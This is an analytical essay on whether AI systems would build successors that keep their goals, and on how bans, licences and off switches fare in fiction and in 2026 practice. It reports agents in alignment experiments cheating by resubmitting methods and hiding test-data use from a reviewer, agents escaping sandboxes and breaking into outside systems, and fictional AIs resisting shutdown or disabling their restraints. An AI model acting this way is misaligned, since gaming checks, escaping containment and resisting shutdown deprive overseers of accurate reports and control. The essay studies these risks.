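A machine that pursues a goal can still have reason to build a successor that might not keep it. Suppose the successor would be ten times as effective but has only a one-in-five chance of keeping the goal, and would otherwise achieve nothing toward it. Building it still doubles the result on average, since 0.2 × 10 = 2. A machine that maximizes its average result should build the successor whenever the chance of keeping the goal, multiplied by the successor's relative effectiveness, is more than 1.

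Over several generations, the gamble looks better to the machine but worse to anyone who trusted it. If each successor is twice as effective as the last and has a 90 percent chance of keeping the goal, ten generations multiply the average result by 1.8 to the power of 10, or about 357. But the chance that the goal survives all ten is only 0.9 to the power of 10, or about 35 percent. People who gave the first machine a good purpose would probably end up with a machine that had lost it, even though each machine had a sound reason to build the next.

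Salib's machine can still refuse for several reasons. A successor with the wrong goal might destroy what the old machine has achieved, which is worse than doing nothing. The old machine might already be close to achieving its goals, or it might be able to wait safely until it has solved alignment. Waiting isn't safe if the owners plan to replace the machine next year, and Salib notes that companies stop running obsolete models.

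*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on Yudkowsky and Soares's website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AIs which can improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any aim. It adds that the improvements won't be the ones people would choose. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Salib less than it seems, because their fictional AI Sable puts off building a smarter version for the reason Salib gives, and Salib agrees that an AI could be very dangerous without improving itself.

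In the bottom rows of the table, he assumes that if an AI can easily align a successor, people can too. This doesn't follow, because people's aims are complicated and they disagree about them, while an AI might want something simple enough to write down and check. An AI with a crude goal could then pass it on reliably long before people could do the same with theirs. Such an AI would have the least reason to hold back from building a successor, and it would also be among the worst to have in charge.

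Selection could have a similar effect. If nine AIs decline to build a successor for fear of losing their goals and a tenth doesn't care, the next generation comes from the tenth. Salib answers that the other nine could act together to stop the tenth, but they would have to find out in time and be strong enough.

An AI that improves itself gradually, as Good suggested, could still end up with different goals. Salib argued in a forum version of his paper that the AI couldn't be relied on to go back once its goals began to shift, because the changed AI would have to reverse the change and would try to keep its new goals. To stop just before the shift, the AI would have to understand its own workings well enough to predict it.

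The strongest objection is that the AI doesn't get to decide. Companies train the next model whether or not the current one would want them to, and they use the current one to do it. Salib wrote when GPT-4 was a leading model and wasn't yet very good at AI research. Since then, AI has begun to speed up that research considerably, as METR found at Anthropic. This doesn't refute his claim about what a self-directed AI would want, because his prediction applied only if AIs had a say. He also set aside AI systems that people use as tools for AI research, and called them a serious danger in their own right. But his argument offers little protection for now.

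### Why a proof is hard to get

A careful machine would want proof that its successor is safe before switching it on. It needs a general guarantee because it can't predict everything a cleverer successor will do. The guarantee might be that the successor acts only after proving that the action serves the goal. The old machine can rely on this only if it believes that whatever the successor proves is true.

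If the old machine and its successor reason from the same axioms, the old machine has to prove that its own method of proof is reliable. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 shows that it can't. A consistent formal system that can handle basic arithmetic can prove "if this statement is provable in the system, then it is true" only for statements that it can already prove. So the old machine can't guarantee in advance that everything its successor might prove will be true.

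The old machine could verify a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor could verify only one with still weaker axioms, so each generation would be able to prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and the mathematician Marcello Herreshoff described this obstacle to self-improving AI in 2013, and later researchers found partial ways around it, for instance by accepting high probability instead of certainty.

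Löb's theorem isn't an obstacle for present-day AI models, because they don't choose their actions by proof. But proving that a successor keeps a goal requires first stating the goal, and whatever goals a trained model has are spread across billions of numbers. As Salib says, an AI that wanted to pass its goals on exactly would first have to be able to read them, and people trying to align AI haven't solved that problem either.

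### What passes between real models

Models can pass on traits without anyone intending it. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated and examined it in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026).

1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, such as cats, and ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
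2. They throw out every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They train a "student", a model without the instruction, on the remaining lists. Nief and colleagues used 10,000 of them each time.
4. They ask the student questions such as what its favorite animal is.

The student often names the teacher's animal, although it has seen only numbers. When the animal was the wolf, a small open model called Qwen named it in 8.9 percent of its answers before training, and afterwards in 50.4 percent in one setup and 97.9 percent in another. No reader could have found the wolf in the data, because the lists never mention it. Another group traced the effect to places where teacher and student would have chosen different digits. When they hid these places during training, the effect disappeared.

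If a fondness for wolves can pass from one model to another this way, a company that trains each model partly on data from the last might also pass on a trait it never noticed. But Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. It appeared when they used LoRA, a kind of training that takes relatively little compute because it leaves a model's original numbers alone and adds a small set of adjustable ones. The added set had to be neither too small nor too large. The best size differed from animal to animal, and no size produced the effect for dolphins. When the researchers retrained all the model's numbers, the effect disappeared.

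The effect also depended on the standing instruction placed before each conversation. The student that named wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers was told in both training and testing that it was Qwen. When it was told in the test that it was ChatGPT, the figure was 19.9 percent, and with no instruction it was 12.9 percent. The 97.9 percent came from a student that was told both times that it was ChatGPT. This makes subliminal learning an unreliable way for a machine to hand down a purpose, but it also means that testing the successor with the wrong instruction could miss a trait that appears in use. Cloud and colleagues had also found the effect reliably in larger OpenAI models. Because OpenAI doesn't disclose how it trains customers' versions of these models, nobody outside the company can say whether the same explanation holds for them.

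Other experiments have had AI deliberately correct a model's behavior. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten known faults, including deception, flattery, power seeking and overconfidence. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and trained a small model for about half an hour. It could not use training data that it or a stronger model had written, which also blocks the route by which the love of wolves passes from one model to another.

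Three to five tests measured each fault, and a method's score on each test was the fraction of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. Chen and colleagues combined the scores with a geometric mean, which for three scores is the cube root of their product. If a method scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0, the ordinary average is 0.6 but the geometric mean is 0, so an agent couldn't succeed by neglecting one test. Agents that worked on only one test found methods that didn't carry over to others.

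The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also improved results on a test that the agents had never seen, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For seven of the faults, 28 experienced safety researchers had also offered ideas, and the best agent method beat the best human one after an average of 6.4 hours of work. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favors the agents. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop a proposal and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts.

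In the trial closest to the stories, one Anthropic model trained another. Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 using only about 2,400 examples. The result scored close to the released model on the ten faults, so in this limited sense one AI gave another the behavior that people wanted.

However, people had chosen the faults and tests beforehand, and the agents only had to raise the scores. The Georges would probably have done well under such a system, since no test would have checked whom they counted as human. Chen and colleagues also excluded 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs because the agents had cheated, for example by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a luckier score, or by using test data and hiding this from the automated reviewer. That reviewer was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so it may have shared their blind spots.

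## Whether bans, limits and off switches hold

People who can't check a new machine or trust its purpose can still refuse to build it, limit what it may become, or keep a way to stop it. Science fiction writers have imagined all three kinds of restriction, which differ most in what they forbid and who has to enforce them.

| Work | What the restriction forbids | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| *Erewhon* (Samuel Butler, 1872) | Every kind of machine invented in the last 271 years, and any new invention | The courts |
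| *Dune* (Frank Herbert, 1965) | Any machine "in the likeness of a human mind" | Religion and custom |
| *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (James P. Hogan, 1979) | General use of a self-improving system before a trial in isolation | Scientists and soldiers |
| *Neuromancer* (William Gibson, 1984) | An AI making itself smarter | An international police force |
| *River of Gods* (Ian McDonald, 2004) | AIs above a set grade of intelligence | Licensing officers |
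| *Person of Interest* (television, 2011 to 2016) | Remembering anything from one day to the next | The machine's own program |
| The Murderbot books (Martha Wells, from 2017) | Disobedience | A device inside each machine |

### Bans

In his 1863 newspaper letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, Butler called on people to destroy every machine immediately and go back to "the primeval condition of the race". He wrote that any objection that this was impossible would prove that people were already slaves. He was at least half joking, but his remark suggests a fair test of control. People who depend on a machine too much to switch it off have lost part of their control over it, even if the switch still works.

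Butler argued the idea more carefully in *Erewhon*. The narrator finds a remote country whose people wrecked their advanced machines some five hundred years earlier. Three chapters, *The Machines*, give his translation of the treatise that persuaded them. Its author fears the speed at which machines are improving, which no plant or animal has ever matched, rather than any machine that already exists. He argues that machines don't need a will of their own to keep improving, because people who use better machines prosper and so keep improving them.

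Meanwhile people come to depend on the machines. Steam power has allowed the population to grow, and suddenly taking it away would be like doubling the population without adding any food. Stopping therefore becomes more painful the longer people wait, and it is easiest while the machines are still harmless. The author admits that people with no machines or mechanical knowledge at all would die out within six weeks, so he doesn't ask them to give up everything. He would have liked to destroy the last five centuries of inventions, but he settles for the last three.

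Only one writer in Erewhon answers him seriously, arguing that machines are extra limbs that people can put down. A spade lengthens the arm, and a train is a "seven-leagued foot" that five hundred people may own at once. On this view, banning machines is like amputating limbs. The argument works for spades and trains, but it fails for a machine that designs its own successor, since no limb does that.

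In Butler's *Erewhon*, the parties argue for several years about a mangle, a laundry machine popular with washerwomen. They rule it dangerous and choose a limit of 271 years because that just excludes it. Age is a crude measure of danger, but it is easy to apply because a judge only has to find out when a machine was invented. The law also treats inventors as if they had typhus, which the Erewhonians consider one of the worst crimes.

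The ban led to a civil war that reportedly halved the population. The opponents of machines won, then burned every treatise on mechanics and every engineer's workshop. But during the war they had used every known improvement in weapons and invented several more. They would probably have lost if they had obeyed their own rule while the other side was still armed.

By the time the narrator of *Erewhon* arrives, hardly anyone breaks the law against machines, and officials forgive him for carrying a watch because they want it for their museum. In the sequel, *Erewhon Revisited* (1901), he returns after twenty years and meets a professor who has a watch exactly like it. The Erewhonians have come to worship the narrator, who left the country by balloon, and they have repealed the laws against machines. They had kept the ban for centuries but gave it up within a generation when their beliefs changed,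 without any machine having to outwit them.

The Butlerian Jihad in *Dune*, a crusade against computers, thinking machines and conscious robots, takes its name from Butler, as Sci Phi Journal explains. Herbert mentions it only briefly, but in his glossary it lasts 93 years and ends more than ten thousand years before the story begins. In prequels by his son Brian and Kevin J. Anderson, it becomes a war against machines that had enslaved humanity.

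Gwern's *Dune notes* collects Herbert's own lines about the revolt and argues that he meant something different. In those lines, people handed their thinking over to machines, hoping to become free, but this let other people with machines enslave them. A later ruler says the revolt was aimed at "a machine-attitude as much as the machines". Popular Science's *‘Dune’ tried to warn us against AI* also says that AI is illegal in *Dune* for reasons readers may not expect. Gwern's reading fits the books Herbert himself wrote. Herbert's ban would stop a machine from improving itself, but he seems to have worried more about people losing their judgment and about who would own the machines.

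The ban has serious drawbacks. Herbert describes two generations of chaos, after which people have to do the work of the lost machines. Schools train human computers called mentats, and starship navigators depend on a drug found on a single desert planet, so whoever holds that planet can threaten all travel. One character sees some benefit, saying that the revolt "took away a crutch" and forced human minds to develop.

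The ban lasts so long because people believe in it. Gwern finds this puzzling, because even the most cynical factions in the books go without thinking machines that would help them enormously. A taboo can restrain people even when no inspector is watching. But the ban's wording, "the likeness of a human mind", is vague, and the engineers of the planet Ix make devices that come close to the forbidden kind or cross the line. In one of the later novels, a young woman has a vision of machines hunting down the last human beings in their burrows, which Gwern connects with Ixian attempts to build self-guiding hunting weapons. The emperor who foresees this danger arranges for humanity to scatter so widely that nothing could find everyone. He does not rely on a stricter ban, because a single planet that kept working on the forbidden machines could be enough to kill everyone if humanity were not scattered.

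### Police and licenses

The world of Gibson's *Neuromancer* depends on AIs, so it needs a narrower rule than a ban. LitCharts' *Turing Police* describes an international agency that makes sure AIs don't become too powerful or self-aware. A dead hacker who survives as a recording tells Case, the protagonist, that "every AI ever built has an electromagnetic shotgun wired to its forehead." He says an AI may write cookbooks, but the police will erase it as soon as it starts working out how to make itself smarter.

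The AI Wintermute can't remove its own restraints, so it hires people, including Case, to do it. It has a clinic repair Case's damaged nerves, and the police begin tracing him from there. According to the William Gibson Wiki, they notice that the operator of an illegal clinic has performed groundbreaking surgery, applied for seven basic patents and acquired control of three medical research consortiums. Without access to Wintermute's thinking, the police detect its activity through the sudden wealth of the people it employs. They arrest Case, and one officer tells him that the treaties behind the agency give it a great deal of flexibility. Wintermute then kills the officers, and Case completes the job he was hired for.

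In William Gibson's *Neuromancer*, the shotgun is pointed at the AI, so the people who remove its restraints are free to move around until somebody notices them. The Turing police also have to stop every attempt. If they have a 99 percent chance of stopping any one attempt, and the attempts are independent, their chance of stopping 69 in a row is only about one half. Once an attempt succeeds, they can no longer enforce the limits, because the new AI is stronger than they are. The police are the only people in the book whose job is to ask whether such an AI would be dangerous, and Gibson doesn't settle whether they were right to worry. The merged AI leaves people alone, but nobody could have known beforehand that it would.

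*River of Gods* is set in 2047, in an India that has broken up into rival states. Laws called the Hamilton Acts grade AIs by intelligence and outlaw the highest grades. Officers called Krishna Cops hunt down illegal AIs, and one officer, Mr. Nandha, calls this "excommunication". Ordinary people lose much less than they would under a full ban, because AIs below the limit still run offices, give advice and play the parts in a hugely popular soap opera.

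A grading system depends on measurement, and an AI's intelligence is harder to measure than the age of a mangle was for Butler's judges. It shows only in what the AI does, and an AI that understands the law has a reason to look less capable than it is. In the novel, minds far above the limit have developed unnoticed, including one behind the soap opera. The law also has no force across the border, so companies can move their AI business to places with looser rules, and a state that enforces the law strictly loses money to one that doesn't.

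McDonald has some sympathy for the AIs that Nandha hunts. They try to understand people, partly through a young woman whose mind is linked to theirs, and because they are illegal everywhere on Earth, they look for a way to leave it. Nandha is honest, hardworking and good at his job, so readers who dislike what he does can't blame corruption and have to decide whether the law is wrong.

### Trying the switch before relying on it

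In *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*, a computer in charge of construction on the Moon is asked to remove a ridge. It chooses a quick method, bombarding the ridge with material from an electromagnetic launcher, and almost kills the people working nearby. It did what it was asked, but lacked the common sense to know that people would never want it done that way. Scientists in the novel could enable such systems to learn common sense and reprogram themselves, but the worldwide computer network would then be changing its own design, and nobody knows whether people could still shut it down.

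Raymond Dyer and his colleagues test whether they can switch off a self-improving system called Spartacus. They install it on a space station, give it a drive to protect itself, and then try in earnest to cut its power, with help from soldiers. If they fail, nobody should install anything like it on Earth.

Dyer's team tests its off switch before anyone depends on the machine, which is the most sensible procedure in any of these stories. Forbin's team sealed Colossus in a mountain without one. Dyer's testers also want to win, so they won't be satisfied with an easy demonstration. Spartacus learns to guard its power supply, then to repair the damage, and finally to fight. People die, and the machine nearly takes the station. The war ends when Spartacus works out that its attackers are living beings that also want to survive, and stops fighting.

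Hogan treats this as a happy ending, and it is for the survivors, but it is much less reassuring as the result of an experiment. Dyer wanted to know whether people could switch the system off, and they couldn't. They survived because Spartacus changed its mind. The experiment wasn't designed to test whether it would, and a second system might not do the same.

A successful shutdown on the station would still not have shown that people would use the switch on Earth. Nobody outside the station would have lost anything if Spartacus had shut down. On Earth the same switch would also turn off hospitals, water supplies and airports, so the people in charge would hesitate to use it even if it worked perfectly. Butler's treatise made the same point about steam.

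To test the worst case, the team gave Spartacus a wish to survive. One could object that this rigged the trial, but if Omohundro is right that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to protect itself, the case isn't unusual.

### Limits built into the machine

A restriction built into the machine, like Asimov's laws, doesn't need anyone to enforce it. Makers can also limit a machine by keeping something from it. In *R.U.R.*, the factory's owners lock the formula for making Robots in a safe, partly to keep it from the Robots themselves. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* notes that when the Robots surround the factory, the formula is the only thing the people inside can bargain with. But one of them has already burned it. The limit holds but saves nobody, because the people have nothing left to offer in exchange for their lives.

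In *Person of Interest*, a programmer named Harold Finch builds the Machine, a system that watches cameras, phones and records to predict attacks for the American government. Dozens of earlier versions had deceived him or tried to escape, and one tried to kill him, so he makes the final version erase its memories every midnight to keep it a useful tool and nothing more. The wipe fails because the Machine, under an invented name, sets up a company whose staff preserve its memories without knowing whom they work for. As in *Neuromancer*, the makers restrained the AI but did not account for the people it could employ.

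Another group then switches on a second system, Samaritan, which has no such limits. The limits on Finch's machine protect people only from that machine, a problem that the other writers mostly avoid. Finch keeps his machine restrained on principle while Samaritan takes over more and more of the country. He gives way only after his restraint has led to the deaths of people close to him.

His friend Root, a former enemy, objects for a different reason. She regards the Machine as alive and thinks Finch has been killing it every night. Wells's Murderbot books start from a similar idea. The narrator, who calls itself Murderbot, is a security guard made of machine parts and human tissue. A company rents it out to protect survey teams. Others of its kind are controlled by a governor module, which punishes disobedience with pain and can kill them, but Murderbot has secretly disabled its own. It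 could now kill anyone it liked, but it keeps doing its job, badly by its own account, and watches serials in its free time.

In *Network Effect* (2020), a software copy of Murderbot meets another guard, Three, whose module still works. The copy gives Three the code to switch the module off, along with some of Murderbot's records so that Three can see what another free machine did. It leaves the choice to Three, which frees itself and helps with a rescue. One machine has altered another without human permission, which would be the start of a disaster in *Second Variety*, but Wells treats it as an act of kindness.

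For a machine like Murderbot, the case against the restriction is strong. If the machine can feel pain, a governor module that hurts it for disobeying is cruel, even if it is useful. Human guards sometimes murder people too, but nobody would fit them with such a device. The module also makes the world less safe than it appears, because an obedient machine's behavior depends on who gives the orders. Before the first book, Murderbot took part in a massacre at a mining site while its module was working. It then disabled the module so that nobody could make it do such a thing again, and it later learns that sabotage caused the massacre. A machine that lives in pain also has a reason to fight its owners that a well-treated machine would not have.

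Wells makes this case easier to accept by having Murderbot narrate. Readers know from the first page that it would rather watch television than hurt anyone. Its clients don't know this, and they are frightened, with good reason, when they find out that its module is off. They come to trust it because it has saved their lives, but a machine with worse intentions might also have saved them for as long as it needed them. The copy that frees Three also takes a risk, and other people would have suffered if it had been wrong about Three.

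The objection also depends on whether the machine has experiences. Readers easily accept that a creature has experiences if it is partly human and complains all the time. Nobody knows whether a trained AI model does, and a model that learned from human writing would probably complain convincingly either way.

The objection doesn't apply equally to every restriction. The governor module, the nightly wipe and erasure by Gibson's police all act on a machine that already exists, while a decision not to build one does nothing to anybody's mind. Someone who thinks that advanced AI may be dangerous and may also be able to suffer therefore has a good reason to prefer banning it to controlling it after it is built. The same person could still accept limits that don't hurt an existing machine, such as keeping it away from weapons.

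### The pauses of 2026

The real restrictions of 2026 followed a supposedly isolated test that went wrong. In July, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which published its investigation in August, counted about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another, of which about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it said it had also held back its largest planned training run of this kind until August 28. Some of Anthropic's models had broken into outside organizations during badly configured tests, and at the end of August the company reported that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

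In his September 12 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed putting outside evaluators inside the AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need to slow down as a whole.

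OpenAI then announced a broader pause in late September. Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run had got past a restriction on its internet access, and that OpenAI was pausing all other training, testing and use of its most capable models where tools were involved. OpenAI gave no date for resuming and said it must first be confident in its additional safeguards. It also shelved the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters. By early October, no restart had been reported.

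These pauses are much closer to Hogan's experiment than to Butler's ban. Each company restricts its own models and can resume whenever it decides it has done enough. The pauses do not forbid an AI to help design its successor. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on September 29 covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Semafor had reported in February that Anthropic was dropping its promise to pause whenever its safeguards fell short, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

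A company in that position needs to know whether its rivals have stopped too, and fiction rarely shows how it could find out. Mountains cut Erewhon off from its neighbors, so nobody there has to ask what other countries are building. A single religion covers most of Herbert's universe. Gibson's police mention treaties, but he never shows one government checking that another is complying. Finch discovers the rival system when it is already running.

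Two companies that would both prefer a pause may still race because each thinks the other only moderately trustworthy. Suppose a company values a pause that everyone keeps at 5, and a race in which nobody pauses at 0. If it pauses while its rival secretly continues, it loses 10. If p is the chance that the rival keeps its promise, pausing is worth 5p − 10(1 − p) on average, which is more than 0 only if p is above two thirds. Inspection can make pausing worthwhile by raising p, without changing what either company wants.

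Inspectors would also have to be quick. The leading American companies were only about two months apart at the start of 2026, so a company in second place that cheated for three months before anyone noticed could already be in first. Large data centers are hard to hide because they use so much power, but an outside observer can't easily tell whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. To find out, inspectors would need the company's records and a way to check that they are complete. Amodei's evaluators could look at such records only if the company and its country allowed it.

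## Whether the stories inform or mislead

Officials who decide whether to inspect a data center, and the people who vote for them, need some idea of what could go wrong inside it. Many got part of that idea from films. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a poll in which 58 percent of respondents said they got information about AI from movies, television and social media. In a 2016 CBS News survey, only 19 percent of respondents had seen none of several AI films such as *The Terminator*.

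On one view, these stories have been useful. Writers described machines that design machines, and designs that nobody can read, decades before any company had to deal with either. Good and Vinge both took science fiction seriously. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024), an article in the *SFRA Review*, presents fiction as a place to test fears. A fear that seems too far-fetched to consider fairly may become credible once a writer works it out in a story, and readers can dismiss the fears that remain implausible. The article concedes that apocalyptic stories may undermine confidence in useful AI.

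The opposite view is that fiction has drawn attention to the wrong danger. Eden made this complaint about films with robot armies. Isabella Hermann, who wrote *Beware of fictional AI narratives* (2020), has criticized the familiar plot in which an AI develops a mind of its own. Vicsek and Pinter (2026) report in *Envisioning AI futures* that she thinks it distracts people from the risks AI already poses.

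Both views could be partly right, since a film can alert people to a real danger and still misinform them about how it would arise. They conflict mainly because the second assumes that worrying about one danger leaves less attention for others. Researchers have tested this assumption and several related claims, but nearly all their evidence concerns AI fiction in general. None of the studies below examines stories about self-improvement separately, so applying the results to those stories takes some guesswork.

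### What the stories contain

*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) surveys 300 fictional and nonfictional works and sorts what people imagine about AI into four pairs of hopes and fears. The hope of a much longer life comes with the fear of losing one's identity, and the hope of a life without work comes with the fear of becoming redundant. People hope AI will satisfy their desires, but fear they will then have no use for one another. They also hope AI will give them power over others, and fear it will turn against them.

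Control connects the two halves of each pair. Colossus gives its owners power until they lose control of it, and Campbell's Machine gives people ease until they can't live without it. Self-improvement has no pair of its own in this scheme, but writers use it as one way to take control away from people. The scheme has no obvious place for Golem or Samantha, who don't rebel or make anyone redundant but lose interest or leave. The scheme also classifies only what people have imagined, so it can't show which fears are sound.

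Christopher Noessel, a designer who writes about technology on screen, tried to measure whether the stories inform or mislead, and described his method in a 2018 post that opened his *Untold AI* series. He listed what an audience could reasonably conclude about real AI from each of the films and television shows he surveyed. He then listed the actions recommended in a handful of manifestos and books on the future of AI, and matched the two lists. He found 22 of the experts' concerns on screen and 27 that no film or show in his survey had touched.

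The shows did best on what kind of AI people should build, including whether its goals match ours and whether anyone can switch it off. They did much worse on the work of building it. Only two of nine concerns about methods appeared, and the missing ones included cooperation between researchers and better design tools. Noessel's explanation is that building things is slow and repetitive, so films reduce it to a montage. The nearest exception was *Person of Interest*, which shows Finch's work on the Machine in flashbacks. Noessel also found no stories about measuring an AI's abilities to notice when it is becoming dangerous, and wrote that he had "no idea" why.

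These gaps matter more for self-improvement than for most other subjects, because the outcome depends on how people build the next machine and who examines it. But Noessel's count exaggerates the gaps. He alone chose the shows and decided what each one taught. Some of the missing concerns, such as the need to fund AI research, would make poor plots. Noessel also left out books. He lists an AI's ability to explain its reasoning as a missing subject, but Asimov wrote about it in 1950, in a story where a Machine tells Byerley's staff that the matter admits of no explanation.

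Noessel then gave awards to the shows that stuck closest to the science. As he explains in *Untold AI video*, a show gained one point for each match with the experts and lost five for repeating a pointless and distracting myth. This weighting would be fair if myths do much more harm than accurate stories do good, but his survey didn't measure harm.

Eight years later, Yu could compare fiction with AI that people actually use. In *Science Fiction Predictions of AI* (2026), he scored well-known works from 0 to 5 on each of fifteen features of real AI. Five features concern how companies created it, six concern what it can do, and four concern how people use and pay for it. He converted each group to a score out of ten and combined them into a total out of 100.

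| Work | Creation | Capabilities | Deployment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (Ted Chiang, 2010) | 6.8 | 4.7 | 8.5 | 65 |
| "50 Things Every AI Working with Humans Should Know" (Ken Liu, 2020) | 7.6 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 62 |
| *Aurora* (Kim Stanley Robinson, 2015) | 6.0 | 6.3 | 6.0 | 61 |
| *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (Robert A. Heinlein, 1966) | 5.6 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 61 |
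| *Avogadro Corp* (William Hertling, 2011) | 6.8 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 60 |

Some details in the stories closely resemble real AI development. In Heinlein's novel, the computer Mike can help organize a revolution but can't reliably tell whether a joke is funny. Two people separately grade batches from his collection of more than eleven thousand jokes so that he can work out what makes one funny. Companies now train models on human judgments in a broadly similar way. The closest match is a story by Ted Chiang, who has also argued that computers won't make themselves smarter. Its characters spend years teaching digital creatures, then have to look for money to keep them running after the company that made them collapses.

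All five works scored zero on the feature Yu calls research discovery. He also found no work from before 2017 that described how widely used chatbots would lead, within a few years, to agents that discover new mathematics. The stories that best anticipated present-day AI therefore leave out the ability that self-improvement needs most. Stories about self-improvement do include it, but they mostly give it to a giant calculator or a robot factory that has little in common with a real AI company.

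These scores are one reader's judgment, made with hindsight. Yu could only compare the stories with what had happened by November 2026, so a story about a runaway loop gets no credit for the loop, even if one begins next year. He agrees with Ursula Le Guin that science fiction describes rather than predicts, and he thinks accuracy is not its most interesting quality.

### What they do to the public

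Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal asked a representative sample of about a thousand people in Britain about eight common ideas about AI, made up of four hopes, each paired with a fear. According to Kelley and colleagues' summary, a strong majority of the eight caused more concern than excitement. The exceptions were the hopes of an easier life and a longer one. A quarter of the respondents thought AI meant robots.

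Films probably contributed to that confusion, but the survey couldn't show it because it had no comparison group of people who had never seen any. It also didn't show that people are generally hostile to AI. In July 2019 Kelley and colleagues surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries, and the most common opinion was that AI could turn out well or badly depending on what happens. Their review also mentions a study that found *New York Times* articles were more often optimistic than pessimistic about AI.

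Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter came closer to testing cause and effect in a 2018 study of American opinion on autonomous weapons, often called killer robots. People who had seen more films with frightening armed AI were more opposed to such weapons. In the study's experiment, mentioning popular culture before asking about the weapons strengthened this link among people who watched a lot of science fiction.

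The researchers randomly chose who received the reminder, but not who had seen the films. People who already distrust armed machines may be more likely to choose or remember those films, so the link doesn't prove that the films changed anyone's mind. Even if they did, they didn't necessarily mislead anyone, since many experts in law and robotics also oppose these weapons.

Vicsek and Pinter instead studied what people are able to imagine. They interviewed 60 students aged 19 to 23 in Budapest, half in 2021 and 2022 and half in 2024 and 2025, after chatbots had become common. None was studying science or engineering, and only 15 said they liked science fiction. The interviewers asked each student to describe a very bad and a very good future with AI, however unlikely, and asked separately what they expected to happen.

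The students easily imagined bad futures, such as robot dictatorships and burning cities. About a third used a film as shorthand, including one who answered, "Like the Matrix!" Their hopes for good futures were short and general, such as better health care or more security. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "imagination gap". Most students didn't expect the films to come true, but thought milder versions of the same problems might occur.

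The interviews are good evidence that students get their images of AI from films, but weaker evidence that films are the reason their fears are more detailed than their hopes. Disasters may be easier to describe than contentment on any subject. Asking the same students about, say, the future of farming would have helped to separate the two explanations. Detailed hopeful accounts of AI exist, as in Banks's Culture novels, but a student who doesn't like science fiction is far more likely to have come across the Terminator.

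Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, of the University of Zurich, tested more directly the claim that dramatic fears crowd out ordinary ones. In 2025 they published three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, who read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, a source of present harms such as bias, or a benefit. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. Participants remained much more concerned about present harms whichever headlines they had read.

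This is the best evidence against the charge of distraction, and the sample is large. But the experiments used headlines that take a few seconds to read, while the charge against fiction concerns decades of films. Survey respondents also give up nothing by worrying about two things, whereas a parliament that spends a month on extinction has a month less for everything else. The experiments make it unlikely that worrying about one risk leaves ordinary people less worried about others, but they can't rule out distraction among the few people who set budgets and write laws.

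### Researchers and officials

Fiction might have more influence through the people who build AI than through the public. Sarah Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed AI researchers about their reading and reported that it had affected how some of them came to the field, explained their work and thought about its ethics. The study was small and relied on the researchers' own recollections, and people who agree to talk about books have probably read more of them than most of their colleagues.

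In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, Beth Singler says that most AI stories are written for and by young white men, and that this directly influences AI researchers and their work. Kanta Dihal says Asimov's laws have become so familiar that a 100-page US Navy report referred to them, which she calls "slightly terrifying". Asimov used the laws as a storytelling device, and his plots depend on them going wrong.

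Published papers show much less influence. In *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science-Fiction in HCI Literature*, Jordan, Mubin and colleagues (2018) searched 5,812 papers from the main conference on human-computer interaction. Only 83 mentioned science fiction, and 51 of those did so once. The mention was trivial in 31 of the 83, such as a quote from someone looking for science fiction books online. The remaining 52 papers make up less than one percent of those searched. One of the papers with the most mentions came from a 1992 panel that included Vinge.

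The field isn't AI research, and the search would have missed a paper that named a film without using the words "science fiction". More importantly, scientists cite work that supports their results and have no reason to cite the novel that made them want to be scientists, so a low count is compatible with everything Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard heard.

*WarGames* (1983) is the best-known case of a film influencing an official. In it, a teenager looking for computer games dials into the computer that runs America's nuclear missiles and nearly starts a war. Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David on the weekend it opened. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory* (2016), Reagan described the plot to advisers and members of Congress a few days later and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like that could really happen. Vessey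 looked into it and reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought. Fifteen months after the screening, Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers.

The film's writers had consulted a good source, Willis Ware, a RAND Corporation engineer who had warned about the same weakness in 1967. His warning had reached specialists, but the film brought it to the president. A film can draw attention to a danger, but it has little influence over what the government then does. Officials might eventually have written such a directive without the film, and Congress later cut back the powers that the directive gave to the National Security Agency.

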